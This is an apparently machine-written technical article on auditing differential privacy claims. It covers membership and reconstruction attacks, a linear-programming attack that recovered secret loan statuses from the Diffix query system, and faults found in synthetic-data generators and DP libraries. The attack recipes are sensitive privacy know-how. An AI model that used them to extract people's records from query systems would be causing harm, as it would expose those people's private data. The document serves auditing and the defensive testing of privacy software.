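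Auditing is harder when the auditor sees only the final model, however many runs are used, so the low black-box bounds may not be due to the single run alone. But the multi-run audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro also used only the final model, and they gave far higher bounds with crafted starting parameters. A one-run bound of 1 is therefore poor evidence that a final model leaks little.

### Auditing without any training run

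All these methods require the auditor to change the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes how to audit a finished model instead, using records known to have been in its training data (members) and records known not to have been (non-members).

The coin flips ensured that a canary's content revealed nothing about whether it was included. Without them, members and non-members may differ in content. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, anyone can separate many of them by vocabulary, without using the model. An audit that doesn't account for this difference could report a violation even for a program that never uses its data.

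A propensity score, the probability that a record is a member given only its content, replaces the coin flip. The auditor estimates it with a separate classifier that has no access to the audited model. If every propensity score is between 0.2 and 0.8, the odds for or against membership based on content alone are at most 4 to 1. The simplest correction therefore subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, from the lower bound on epsilon.

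That penalty is too severe for records whose content reveals little, so Cebere and colleagues also correct each guess separately. In the version for trade-off curves, the auditor always keeps a guess about a record whose propensity is 0.5, but keeps it with probability 1/4 if the propensity is 0.8 and about 1/100 if it is 0.99. The auditor can then apply the usual one-run calculation to the remaining guesses.

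The auditor must assume that the estimated propensities do not understate how much a record's content reveals about membership. Nobody can verify this from the data, because a better classifier might find a difference between members and non-members that the first one missed. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the propensity model so that sceptics can try to refute it. The method also assumes that the records are independent draws and that the two groups overlap. In the email experiment, the members came from Enron's archive and the non-members from a collection used in spam research. Classifiers could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and the corrected bound was zero.

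The correction can be large even when the groups look alike. For a small GPT-2 language model tuned on Wikipedia text, with generated text as the non-members, the uncorrected audit gave a μ of 1.86 after 150 passes through the data, while the corrected lower bounds ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the propensity model. The experiments on real images and text did not test a claimed epsilon, so they show that the method can measure leakage but not that it can catch a faulty DP-SGD implementation.

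A model provider could make the propensity assumption much safer by setting aside a random sample of records before training. Members and non-members would then come from the same distribution, and a standard one-run audit would apply. Official test sets do not always match the training distribution. In a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could often tell the training images from test images taken by the same cameras. A provider who knows which records the auditor will use could also train on the supposed non-members, which would hide the leak.

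## Using reconstruction attacks as audits

In a one-run audit, the attacker guesses whether each canary was in the training data. A reconstruction attack tries to recover the content of records, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a whole photograph. Such attacks are older than differential privacy and helped to motivate it. They can also refute a claimed epsilon, as long as the auditor knows how often a guess would be right without the program's output.

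### Recovering a secret column from noisy counts

Suppose a table holds a secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they defaulted on a loan. An analyst may pick any subset of people and ask how many have a 1, and the system adds noise to each answer. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that if the noise is much smaller than √n, an analyst who asks enough of these questions can recover all but a small fraction of the bits.

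The attack works because a badly wrong guess at the column can't match all the answers. In a dataset of n = 10,000 people, a candidate column with 1,000 wrong bits typically has a total on a random subset that differs from the true total by about √1,000/2, or 16. If the noise never exceeds 5, any query where the two totals differ by more than 10 rules the candidate out, and slightly more than half of all queries do. There are 2^10,000 possible columns, and each query eliminates on average over half of the remaining bad ones, so after 10,000 queries there is almost certainly no column left with 1,000 or more errors. With noise of around √n, or 100, the same candidate would fit nearly every answer.

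That threshold is also roughly where differential privacy begins to offer real protection. If the system answers n random queries with Gaussian noise of standard deviation √n, each person's bit affects about n/2 answers. Then μ is √(n/2)/√n, or about 0.7, regardless of the table's size.

Nobody can check 2^10,000 columns one by one. The analyst instead lets each unknown bit x′ᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The 2003 version accepts any column that fits every answer to within a fixed error. A version from 2007 copes better with occasional large errors. If a_q is the published answer to query q, it finds the column that minimises the total misfit,

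Σ_q |a_q − Σ_{i in q} x′ᵢ|, with every x′ᵢ between 0 and 1,

and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. The same approach works on other statistics. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general recipe as writing the published figures as approximate linear equations in the secret column and solving them.

### The attack on Diffix

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) used the 2007 version against Diffix, a commercial system that sits in front of a database and gives noisy answers to counting queries. Its vendor, Aircloak, had invited attacks in a bounty programme with prizes of up to $5,000.

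The main obstacle was asking about random subsets. Diffix added another layer of noise for every condition in a query, so listing the members of a subset would have added too much noise for the answer to be useful. Cohen and Nissim instead selected each subset with a single condition, using the customer numbers as a source of randomness. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted the customers for whom a chosen digit of the result was even.

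The target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, and the secret was whether each loan had a particular status. The attackers knew the customer numbers. They chose a range of numbers containing 73 loans and asked 3,500 queries, each answered with noise of standard deviation 4. The linear program recovered the secret for all 73 loans, and for every loan in three other ranges containing 110, 130 and 142 loans.

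In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation reached 7. Each program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

Diffix had never claimed an epsilon, so the attack contradicts only its looser promise of anonymity. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018), which describes the attacked version, promised strong anonymity with unlimited queries and no privacy budget. It judged anonymity by criteria from European data protection law, such as whether an analyst can single out a person, and it already listed Dinur and Nissim's method among the known attacks. Aircloak said it had fixed the problem the attack exposed. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that does not allow arithmetic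 in queries, so this attack cannot run on it. The paper states that epsilon does not apply to the system.

A given customer falls into about 1,225 of the 3,500 queries. If each answer had independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, μ would be √1,225/4, or 8.75, and the 3,500 answers together would have an epsilon of about 75 at a delta of 0.00001. One of those answers alone would have an epsilon of about 0.9 at the same delta.

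### From a success rate to an epsilon

Suppose an auditor draws a record uniformly at random from k candidates, adds it to a fixed dataset and runs the program. The attack must name the record. Let D_z be the dataset with candidate z, D₀ the dataset without any of the candidates, and S_z the set of outputs for which the attack names z. By the definition of differential privacy,

Pr[M(D_z) ∈ S_z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S_z] + δ.

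The attack names only one candidate per output, so the sets S_z do not overlap and their probabilities on D₀ add up to at most 1. Averaging the inequality over the k candidates gives

success rate ≤ e^ε/k + δ.

This limit exceeds 1 when e^ε is larger than k, so it is useless for large epsilons. A better one is available under the replace-one relation, where the datasets with different candidates are neighbours of each other. Take δ = 0 and fix an output. Each of the k − 1 other candidates is at least e^(−ε) times as likely to have produced it as the named one. All candidates were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' theorem the named one is correct with probability at most

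e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1).

A positive delta raises this limit by less than delta. If the program's claim uses the add/remove relation, exchanging two candidates counts as two changes, so the auditor must either use the first formula or replace e^ε with e^(2ε) in the second.

For a success rate s, the second formula becomes ε ≥ ln((k − 1)s/(1 − s)). If an attack identifies the right one of 16 candidates 60% of the time, epsilon is at least ln(15 × 0.6/0.4), or 3.1. For recovering random bits, k = 2, as it is for guessing presence in a one-run audit, so 95% accuracy again gives 2.9. These bounds do not account for sampling error. If the 60% comes from 100 runs, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 2.8.

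The 100 guesses can also come from a single run. The one-run game that Mahloujifar and colleagues play with pairs of canaries also works with sets of k, where the attack guesses which member of each set was in the training data. The attack may abstain on sets where it is unsure, as described in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025). The theorem for many correlated guesses still applies, with e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) as the probability of a correct guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) proves this as part of a more general result.

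### When guessing content gives a stronger bound

More candidates make a correct guess harder to explain by luck. The table uses the replace-one formula with δ = 0.

| Candidates | Success by luck | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Lower bound from 100 correct guesses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 99.97% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 15% | 99.5% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% | 10.4 |

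Testing a claim of epsilon = 8 by guessing whether a record is present takes at least 11,000 runs on each dataset, because the tester has to measure a tiny false positive rate. If the record is instead drawn at random from 1,000 candidates, the chance of a lucky guess is known to be one in a thousand, and eleven correct guesses in eleven runs would refute the claim.

An attack that seldom succeeds can still be useful for an audit. Suppose a program publishes a histogram with 1,000 bars and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to each. The auditor places one person in a random bar, subtracts everyone else's counts from the output and guesses the highest bar. The guess is right about 12% of the time. Twelve correct guesses in 100 runs give a lower bound on epsilon of 4.3, whereas the basic presence test with 100 runs per dataset cannot give a bound above 3.3.

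Content is the worse target when some candidates are hard to tell apart. Suppose the candidates in the hospital count are patients with zero, one and two matching rows, and the Laplace noise has scale 1, so the true epsilon is 2. The best attack names the right patient 60% of the time, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of only 1.1. Dropping the patient with one row, who is easily confused with the other two, raises the bound to 1.5.

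An audit of standard differential privacy needs candidate records that differ greatly. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, study a weaker guarantee that hides only small changes to a record and so needs less noise. Their attack simulates the model that each of ten candidates would have produced and picks the candidate whose model is closest to the published one. When the candidates were similar, the attack identified the record about as often under the weaker guarantee as under the standard one. An auditor using such candidates could easily miss that a program had too little noise for the standard claim.

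The number of candidates can also be too large. At an epsilon of 10, an attacker can guess almost perfectly whether a record is in the data, but has only about a one in 45,000 chance of naming a random nine-digit number. A failed attempt to extract the full number would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether epsilon is 1 or 10. The auditor could limit the secret to a few thousand values.

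### Reconstruction robustness and private training

Naming one of k candidates is a special case of reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives a definition that also covers approximate guesses. The attacker knows every training record except one, and has a prior, a probability distribution over the missing record's possible values. An error function measures how far the guess is from the true record. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack achieves an error of η or less with probability above γ.

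The baseline, κ, is the best success rate of an attacker who ignores the output and always makes the same guess. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits γ to at most e^ε × κ. For an exact match among k equally likely candidates, κ is 1/k, which gives the first limit derived above. For an approximate match, κ is the total probability of the records close enough to the best single guess to count as a success, so a more lenient definition of success raises the baseline.

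Balle and colleagues also built an attack. They trained many models, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, and then trained a neural network to reconstruct the image from a model's parameters. The attack recovered recognisable training images from classifiers trained without privacy, but it failed against models trained with DP-SGD, even at epsilons far too large to prevent membership inference. This is partly because a whole image contains much more information than the one bit of membership, so it is much harder to guess without the model.

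The other part was the attack, which saw only the final model. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, gave the attacker every noisy gradient. This attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and searches for the image whose gradients best match what remains. The reconstructions were orders of magnitude better at large epsilons, but they became good only at epsilons between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. Hayes and colleagues also obtained an upper limit on success for an attacker who chooses from a shortlist of candidates, and their attack closely matched it.

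The averaging argument for e^ε/k also works with a whole trade-off curve f. It limits the success rate to 1 − f(1/k), which can be tighter than earlier limits. For DP-SGD without random sampling, which satisfies μ-GDP, the limit becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/k) + μ). With k = 10 candidates and μ = 1, this is 39%, compared with 52% from the earlier bound by Balle and colleagues, which uses Rényi differential privacy.

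Hayes and colleagues also found that DP-SGD settings with the same epsilon and delta can allow quite different reconstruction rates. One pair of epsilon and delta fixes only part of the trade-off curve, while an attack on ten candidates depends on the curve at a false positive rate of 10%. For example, randomised response with ten possible answers and an epsilon of 2 reveals the true answer 45% of the time, while Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 0.00001 limits the attacker to a 22% success rate. An auditor therefore can't reliably estimate epsilon from a low reconstruction rate without knowing the type of noise.

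### Why the secrets must be random

Suppose 90% of patients in a dataset don't have a certain disease. An attacker who guesses "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time without looking at the output. If an auditor treated the disease column as fair coin flips, the k = 2 formula would give a lower bound of 2.2 on epsilon, even for a program that publishes nothing.

The general bound by Swanberg and colleagues corrects for this. If a guess would be right with probability p without the output, and s with it, then for δ = 0

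ε ≥ ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

When s and p are both 90%, the bound is zero. For the correction to work, p must reflect everything the attacker knows. A person's age, job and education may together predict their income far better than the overall average does. An auditor who overlooks this sets p too low and may report a violation that does not exist. The bound also assumes that the target records are independent, which may not be true of records from members of the same family.

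Violations are harder to detect when the baseline accuracy is high. Swanberg and colleagues generated 100 records at a time from a model of US survey data, so that they knew the prior exactly, and published noisy three-way tables at an epsilon of 1. Their attack recovered the sex column with 65% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 56% from the prior alone. This implies an epsilon of roughly 0.4 by the formula above, before accounting for sampling error. To contradict the claim at 95% confidence, an attack would have needed more than 84% accuracy on that column, and more than 80% on most others.

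Another way to establish a baseline is to run the attack on people who were not in the data. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), a study of 14 reconstruction attacks on published tables, compared results for people who were in the data with results for people who were not. In one experiment, the attacker knew everything about a person except whether their income was high or low. The table shows the average score of three attacks. The scores weight accuracy on high and low incomes equally, so guessing the same value for everyone scores 50%.

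| Publication method | People in the data | People outside it | Lower bound on epsilon from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes rare records, publishes the rest) | 92.8% | 72.8% | 1.3 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no privacy claim) | 86.4% | 72.9% | 0.7 |
| Synthpop (statistical model, no privacy claim) | 73.7% | 72.1% | 0.06 |
| MST (private generator), ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.004 |
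| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | 0.02 |

The attacks on Synthpop are right nearly three-quarters of the time, but they are right almost as often about people whose data the program never used. The attacks use the relationship between income and other attributes in the population, which differential privacy allows them to use.

The last column follows from the definition of differential privacy, which implies that, apart from delta, including a person's data can reduce the rate of wrong guesses about them by a factor of at most e^ε. The column ignores sampling error, and the gaps for Synthpop and MST are within that error. The comparison is valid but insensitive. For example, if a program claimed an epsilon of 1 and attacks scored 55% on outsiders, they would need to score above 83% on people in the data to refute the claim.

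Reconstruction attacks are especially poor at testing large epsilons for these generators. Across six private methods, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 10 increased the attacks' scores by 5.7 to 11.4 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by −0.9 to +3.4 points. Golob and colleagues attribute the smaller change to the limited structure that each generator can represent, and note that membership inference against two of the methods keeps improving up to an epsilon of 1,000. An audit based on reconstructing real attributes could easily pass a generator whose claimed epsilon is 10 but whose actual epsilon is 1,000.

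An auditor who plants random secrets avoids both problems. The baseline is exactly 1/k, no other attribute helps to predict the secret, and the records are independent by construction. Swanberg and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 language model tuned with DP-SGD. They inserted 100 canaries, each made of a unique label followed by one of ten newly created words, and guessed the word that the final model gave the highest probability after the label. They also calculated how well the best possible attack would do on an idealised version with Gaussian noise. With uniformly random secrets, that attack almost reached the theoretical limit. With secrets distributed like real passwords or names, it fell short, so even the best possible attack would have given a looser bound. At an epsilon of 10, the attack on the actual model did much worse than the ideal, probably in part because it used only the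 final model.

### Query systems that undercount their budget

A private query system deducts the epsilon of each answer from a total budget and stops answering when the budget runs out. If the code deducts too little, each answer can have the right amount of noise while the answers together reveal far more than the claimed total allows. An audit that tests one query at a time would miss this error.

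The simplest way to expose the fault is to repeat a query and average the answers, but this reveals nothing new on the many systems that store their answers or reuse the same noise for a repeated query. Dinur and Nissim use different but overlapping queries, so each answer gives new information about the same secrets.

Suppose a system claims a total epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.00001. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to every count, so each query uses an epsilon of about 0.9, but a bug makes the system include only the first query in its total. The auditor creates a table of 100 people, gives each a random bit and asks about 1,150 random subsets. Based on Cohen and Nissim's simulations, the linear program should recover about 95 of the bits. If the claim were true, an attacker could recover at most about 73 on average. Since 95 correct guesses give a lower bound of 2.2 on epsilon,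 one session is enough to refute the claim.

The true epsilon for the 1,150 answers is about 43, so the audit greatly understates the leak. This is partly because an auditor can never prove an epsilon above 3.5 from 100 guesses, and partly because the linear program has to work out all the bits at once. To get a tighter figure, an auditor can fix 99 of the bits, randomise only the last, and use all the answers to test for that bit. This test would almost never be wrong, but each session yields only one guess, so the auditor would have to restart the system at least ten times to refute a claimed epsilon of 1.

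Diffix had no privacy budget, but the attack on it shows what could happen to a system whose budget never runs out. A library that spends the same budget twice makes a much smaller error, at most doubling epsilon under simple composition. Reconstruction would probably miss this error, since the linear program recovered barely enough information to prove that epsilon was at least 2.2 when its true value was 43. Inspecting the calls that deduct from the budget would be a more reliable test.

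## Testing synthetic-data generators and finding faults inside the code

Organisations that want to share a dataset without sharing anyone's records often publish synthetic data, which are artificial records with similar statistics. A private generator fits a statistical model or a neural network to the real data, adding noise along the way, and then draws artificial records from the result. These programs are hard to audit because each output is a whole table and the code has many steps that can go wrong. In their practitioners' guide *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) still call for an empirical audit before anyone uses or shares the data.

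### Six generators tested from the outside

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited two implementations each of three generators. PrivBayes works out which columns depend on which and measures those relationships with Laplace noise. MST counts combinations of values in selected sets of columns and adds Gaussian noise to the counts. DPWGAN trains two neural networks against each other, a generator that invents records and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator uses real data, so only its training needs gradient clipping and noise.

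Each experiment fitted 10,000 models. The auditors used 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to compute the bound.

The first experiments used ordinary datasets of 1,000 records and attacks with access only to the synthetic records. One attack measured the distance from the canary to the nearest synthetic record, which many software vendors use as a measure of privacy. The other ran queries about the canary on the synthetic table and trained a classifier on the answers. The query attack found violations in 16 of 24 experiments, and the distance attack found them in only 7. In the nine that the distance attack missed, it did hardly better than random guessing, so a vendor who relies on this distance could overlook a complete failure of protection.

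All 16 violations were in the four implementations that had not been part of a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. The auditors read the code and found that each of the four takes its categories or value ranges from the real data. This is the rare-disease fault described earlier, where one patient adds a new line to the output.

The auditors looked for other faults by building tiny neighbouring datasets with identical categories. They also fixed in advance which columns PrivBayes and MST would measure, so the bounds below test the noise but not the column selection. The claimed epsilon is 4.

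| Implementation | Bound from artificial records | Bound with more access | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | 4.35 | 4.62 (fitted model) | Categories read from the data; probably another in preprocessing |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | 2.64 | 3.35 (fitted model) | Categories read from the data |
| MST, NIST entry | 0 | 2.06 (fitted model) | None |
| MST, SmartNoise | 0 | 3.22 (fitted model) | Categories read from the data |
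| DPWGAN, NIST entry | 0 | 2.88 (inserted gradients) | Training length depends on the data |
| DPWGAN, Synthcity | Above 4 | – | Categories read from the data; random seed reused |

The bounds for MST and DPWGAN assume a Gaussian trade-off curve. For three of the six implementations, testing only the synthetic records gave a bound of zero, even though an auditor with more access could prove an epsilon of 2 or 3. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that an implementation stays within its claimed epsilon.

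A failed test may also not reveal the cause. For DataSynthesizer, the bound of 4.62 showed that something other than the categories was wrong, but Annamalai and colleagues could say only that a preprocessing step was the most likely cause. An older version of the same library added about half the noise it needed. Their audit measured an epsilon of 2.03 for a claim of 1 and 3.92 for a claim of 2, but it missed the fault at a claim of 10 because 2,000 test runs cannot prove an epsilon that high.

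The competition's expert reviewers had approved DPWGAN, and the audit found its fault only after trying unusual settings. With batches of one record and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the attack on the synthetic records gave a lower bound of 35.8 on the true epsilon. When the claimed epsilon is below 0.7, the program uses the exact number of records to determine when its privacy budget has run out, so it trains for different numbers of steps on neighbouring datasets. The attacks with more access did not detect a large violation because they examined the discriminator, and the fault mainly affects the generator.

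The figure of 35.8 is much less certain than the violation. With 1,000 runs per dataset, an attack that makes no errors gives a lower bound on epsilon of 5.6 by the direct formula and about 36 by the Gaussian conversion at a delta of 0.00001. A difference in the number of training steps need not follow a Gaussian curve, so the bound from these runs is at most 5.6, which is still enough to refute a claim of 0.1.

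### PATE-GAN: a violation in every implementation

To protect the real data, PATE-GAN splits the records into separate groups and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on whether a synthetic record looks real, and the program adds Laplace noise to the vote counts. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns only from the student. Each person's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only that teacher's vote.

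Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public implementations at a claimed epsilon of 1, using only the synthetic records they generated. One test used four identical records of (0, 0, 0) and a canary of (1, 1, 1). The other used real medical records, with a real patient as the canary. All six exceeded the claimed epsilon in both tests. With 400 final runs per dataset, the audit could not have returned a bound above about 4.7.

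To find the faults behind these results, the auditors logged which records each teacher received, tracked the teachers' losses and the privacy accounting, and read the code. They listed 19 privacy violations. Two implementations had no teachers, only a single discriminator that received all the data, and did not track the privacy budget. In a third, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the same group of records. A fourth drew new groups at every step, so each teacher eventually received the whole dataset.

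The first public release also copied the exact class frequencies from the real data. Classifiers trained on its artificial data fell about 3% short of the accuracy in the original PATE-GAN paper with this leak, and about 25% short without it. Part of the method's published accuracy may therefore have come from information that its epsilon did not cover.

The SmartNoise version is the hardest to explain. Its only listed fault is a missing logarithm in the accounting, which makes the calculated epsilon far too high. That should make the program stop training early and leak less, yet the audit still measured an epsilon above 1. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be PATE-GAN's privacy analysis, which omits a condition required by the theorem it builds on, but they left that question to later work. The Borealis AI version has the same accounting error, so two of the 19 listed violations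 overstate epsilon and would not by themselves cause a leak.

### Private Evolution: a bound below the claim

Private Evolution generates synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server writes a list of candidate texts, and each participating user's device votes for the ones most similar to the user's own texts. The server receives only the vote totals, with Gaussian noise added. It keeps the most popular candidates, uses a language model to generate new ones based on the votes, and repeats the process.

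Aketi and colleagues tested whether the totals reveal that a particular user was eligible to take part. The unit of protection is the user, with all of their reviews or tweets. The auditor replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes designed to attract the canary user's votes, and looked at the noisy totals, which contain more information than the final text. For a theoretical epsilon of 1.695, the main experiments gave these bounds:

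| Canary user | Probes | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
| Real user | None | 0.268 |
| Real user | Paraphrases of the user's texts | 0.682 |
| Invented user with random strings | Other random strings | 1.110 |

The audit found no violation and no bug. Real users were harder to detect because other people's votes also landed on the probes.

The statistics alone can explain the gap between 1.110 and 1.695, so it doesn't show that the method leaks less than its theory allows. The audit used the direct formula, which does poorly with Gaussian noise, and the canary user took part in only a tenth of the runs. Even if the probes received all of the canary's votes and nobody else's, the best possible distinguisher would be expected to prove an epsilon of about 1.0 for one canary with a million runs per dataset. The best of five canaries would reach about 1.1 by chance, so the random strings performed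 about as well as any attack could.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) is among the works that argue for audits that do not depend on how a generator works, because there are now so many techniques. It bases its case on testing the published data, which is convenient for someone who receives a synthetic dataset. But a developer fixing the program needs to know which line of code is at fault.

### Recording one run and replaying it

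A private program consists of components that add noise to quantities computed from the data, and of surrounding code that prepares those quantities and decides what to do next. The decisions may depend on earlier noisy results but not on the data directly. The grey-box tool of Cebere and colleagues, Re:cord-play, checks this separation with two runs:

1. **Record.** Run the program on D. At every call to a noise-adding component, log the type of component, its settings, its input, its output and the state of the random number generator after the call.
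2. **Replay.** Run the program on the neighbouring dataset D′ from the same random state. At every call, check that the component and its settings match the log, and store the new input. Then return the logged output instead of drawing new noise, and restore the logged random state.
3. **Compare.** For every call, measure the distance between the two inputs and check that it does not exceed the declared sensitivity.

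Returning the logged output removes differences that are due to chance. For example, a program might publish a noisy count of patients and then a histogram of their ages, with one age band for every ten patients. D has 99 patients, D′ has 100, and the first run produces a noisy count of 101.4. If the program uses the noisy count to choose the number of bands, it gets 10 in both runs, because the second run also receives 101.4. With fresh noise, the second run might have produced 97.8 and 9 bands, which would make correct code look faulty.

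If the program mistakenly uses the true count, it makes 9 bands in the first run and 10 in the second. Since the noisy count was the same in both runs, private data must have affected the number of bands in some other way. The developer can make the tool check for this by adding one line of code that requires the number of bands to be equal in both runs.

The method can miss the fault in the same example. With 97 and 98 patients, the faulty program would make 9 bands both times and pass. A pass applies only to the pair of datasets and the sequence of steps in that run. Cebere and colleagues say the tool may also miss an error that occurs rarely, for instance in 0.01% of runs.

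A difference between the runs proves that the code departs from the structure its privacy proof assumes. It does not always prove that the output leaks, since a program might, for example, compute something from the raw data and never use it. The tool identifies the call where the problem appears but not its cause. An input that changed too much could be due to a missing clipping step or to the use of the wrong variable.

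### Sampling components that nobody has vetted

The two-run method assumes that the noise-adding components work correctly. For components not known to work correctly, Cebere and colleagues add a statistical test called Re:cord-play-sample. The log already contains each component's inputs from the runs on D and D′. The auditor runs the component many times on each input and trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart, which gives an estimated trade-off curve.

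The tool converts this curve into a privacy loss distribution, which describes how often each value of the log-likelihood ratio occurs. A privacy accountant can combine these distributions across components, using estimates for the untrusted components and exact formulas for the rest. This gives an epsilon for the whole program on that pair of datasets, and the tool compares it with the claimed epsilon.

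This takes much less computation than sampling the entire program, because the slow preprocessing happens only twice and a component that returns a single number may need only a few thousand samples. It also avoids relying on the extremely rare events that an outside auditor would need to observe in the earlier example with twenty noisy counts.

However, the figure is an estimate, not a lower bound at a stated confidence. The estimated curve has sampling error and the conversion deliberately rounds the privacy loss up, so a result slightly above the claim may be a false alarm. A poor classifier can also make the result too low. Before publishing a violation, an auditor should retest the suspect component with the confidence intervals from ordinary audits.

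### Faults in widely used libraries

The audit of 12 libraries describes these faults:

| Library and component | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | Uses data from before clipping |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Computes the sensitivity from the lower limit only |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Reads the list of labels from the data |
| MOSTLY AI, numeric columns | Spends one budget twice; raw counts decide which steps run |
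| Synthcity, PrivBayes | A raw score decides the model's structure; the noise can be zero |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM | Read each column's largest value from the data |
| Private-PGM, JAM | Declares too low a sensitivity |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | Divides by a number that depends on the dataset size |
| SmartNoise SQL, accounting | Reports too high an epsilon |

The paper reports 13 violations, but its summary table marks only 12 faults, and one of those, in SmartNoise SQL, is not a leak. MOSTLY AI makes decisions based on raw data in more than one place, which may account for the difference. The libraries may contain more faults, because Cebere and colleagues generally stopped testing an implementation once they had found one. They found no faults in the parts of OpenDP, Google's library, JAX-Privacy and PipelineDP that they tested.

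SmartNoise's covariance function makes a clipped copy of the data but computes the covariance from the original. The declared sensitivity is correct for the clipped copy, so the fault shows only when a value lies outside the clipping limits. The fault resembles the unclipped sum of ages described earlier, but its effect grows faster because variance depends on squared distances. If every existing record is 0, adding a record of 1,000 changes the variance 100 times as much as adding a record of 100. The replay method catches the fault with one extreme record because it measures how far that record moves the input to the noise component.

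Diffprivlib's logistic regression classifier builds its list of possible labels from the training data. This is the same fault as in the rare-disease example, except that it exposes a label in the finished model instead of a line in a table. The replay method detects it because the program takes different steps when one person adds a label. Requiring users to supply the list of labels fixes the fault.

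The library's linear regression has what looks like a typo. The sensitivity of one term should be whichever of the feature's two limits is larger in absolute value, squared, but the code uses the lower limit for both. For a feature between 0 and 100, it therefore sets the sensitivity to 0 instead of 10,000, which calls for no noise.

For a numeric column, MOSTLY AI may run one private step to estimate the range and another to find values that are not rare. Each step uses the full epsilon, but the program counts it only once, so when both run, a claimed epsilon of 1 is actually 2. Both calls appear in the log.

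The program decides whether to run the second step by comparing the exact number of different values in the column with a threshold such as 100. One person with a new value can push that number over the threshold. The program also computes private quantiles of sequence lengths only if some sequence has a length other than 1. An observer who can tell that the quantiles were computed learns that such a sequence exists.

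JAM is an example of how a correct program can later acquire a fault. It selects statistics by subtracting one error score from another. Replacing a person's record can change each score by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity of the difference is 4. The original research code used 4, and the mistake seems to have appeared when developers moved the code to Private-PGM.

The error in SmartNoise SQL has the opposite effect from the others, making the program report a higher epsilon than necessary. A formula for combining many queries should contain log(1/δ), but the code uses 1/δ. At a δ of 0.00001, this makes a square-root term about 93 times too large, so the program always falls back on looser formulas. Users lose accuracy or run out of budget early, but their data have at least the stated protection. The sampling test found the error because its estimate was far below the reported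 epsilon.

### Infinite and undefined values

The auditors also inserted records containing infinity or NaN, an undefined value that passes through many clipping steps. Of the ten components in the published results, seven failed on both values: SmartNoise's logistic regression, PrivBayes and AIM in dpmm, PrivBayes in Synthcity, both Diffprivlib regressions, and DP-SGD in Opacus. Some stopped with an error, and others output NaN.

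Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that the developers probably never meant to support such inputs. Whether a failure breaks the claim therefore depends on how the documentation defines valid data. Someone who collects data through a web form may not be able to guarantee that every value is finite.

They single out Google's library for handling these values correctly throughout, either by removing them or by raising an error before using any privacy budget. Removing them is safer, because an error the analyst can see is itself an output and reveals the invalid record.

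### Replies from the maintainers

Developers have been slow to repair these faults. Annamalai and colleagues reported the ones they found in February 2024, and by May only two of the five teams had replied. Hazy's library had a new warning for users when it reads categories from the data, but Synthcity's latest version still had both the category fault and the reused random seed. Ganev and colleagues reported the PATE-GAN faults in June 2024, listing the lines of code and possible fixes, but developers had repaired none of them by February 2025.

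Cebere and colleagues gave maintainers 60 days' notice before publication. They promise in their paper to describe the repairs, but the paper contains no such description. In a blog post, they report that the maintainers of several libraries have agreed to run the tests automatically whenever the code changes, but they do not name the libraries. They recorded the exact version of each library they tested, so users can check whether the faulty lines are still in their installed version.

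### Alternatives to testing

Google's differential privacy library includes a stochastic tester, which generates small databases, removes users from them, runs an algorithm many times on each version and compares histograms of the outputs. The tester automates the search for neighbouring datasets and can catch mistakes that developers introduce during updates. But it is a black-box test, so it does not locate the fault.

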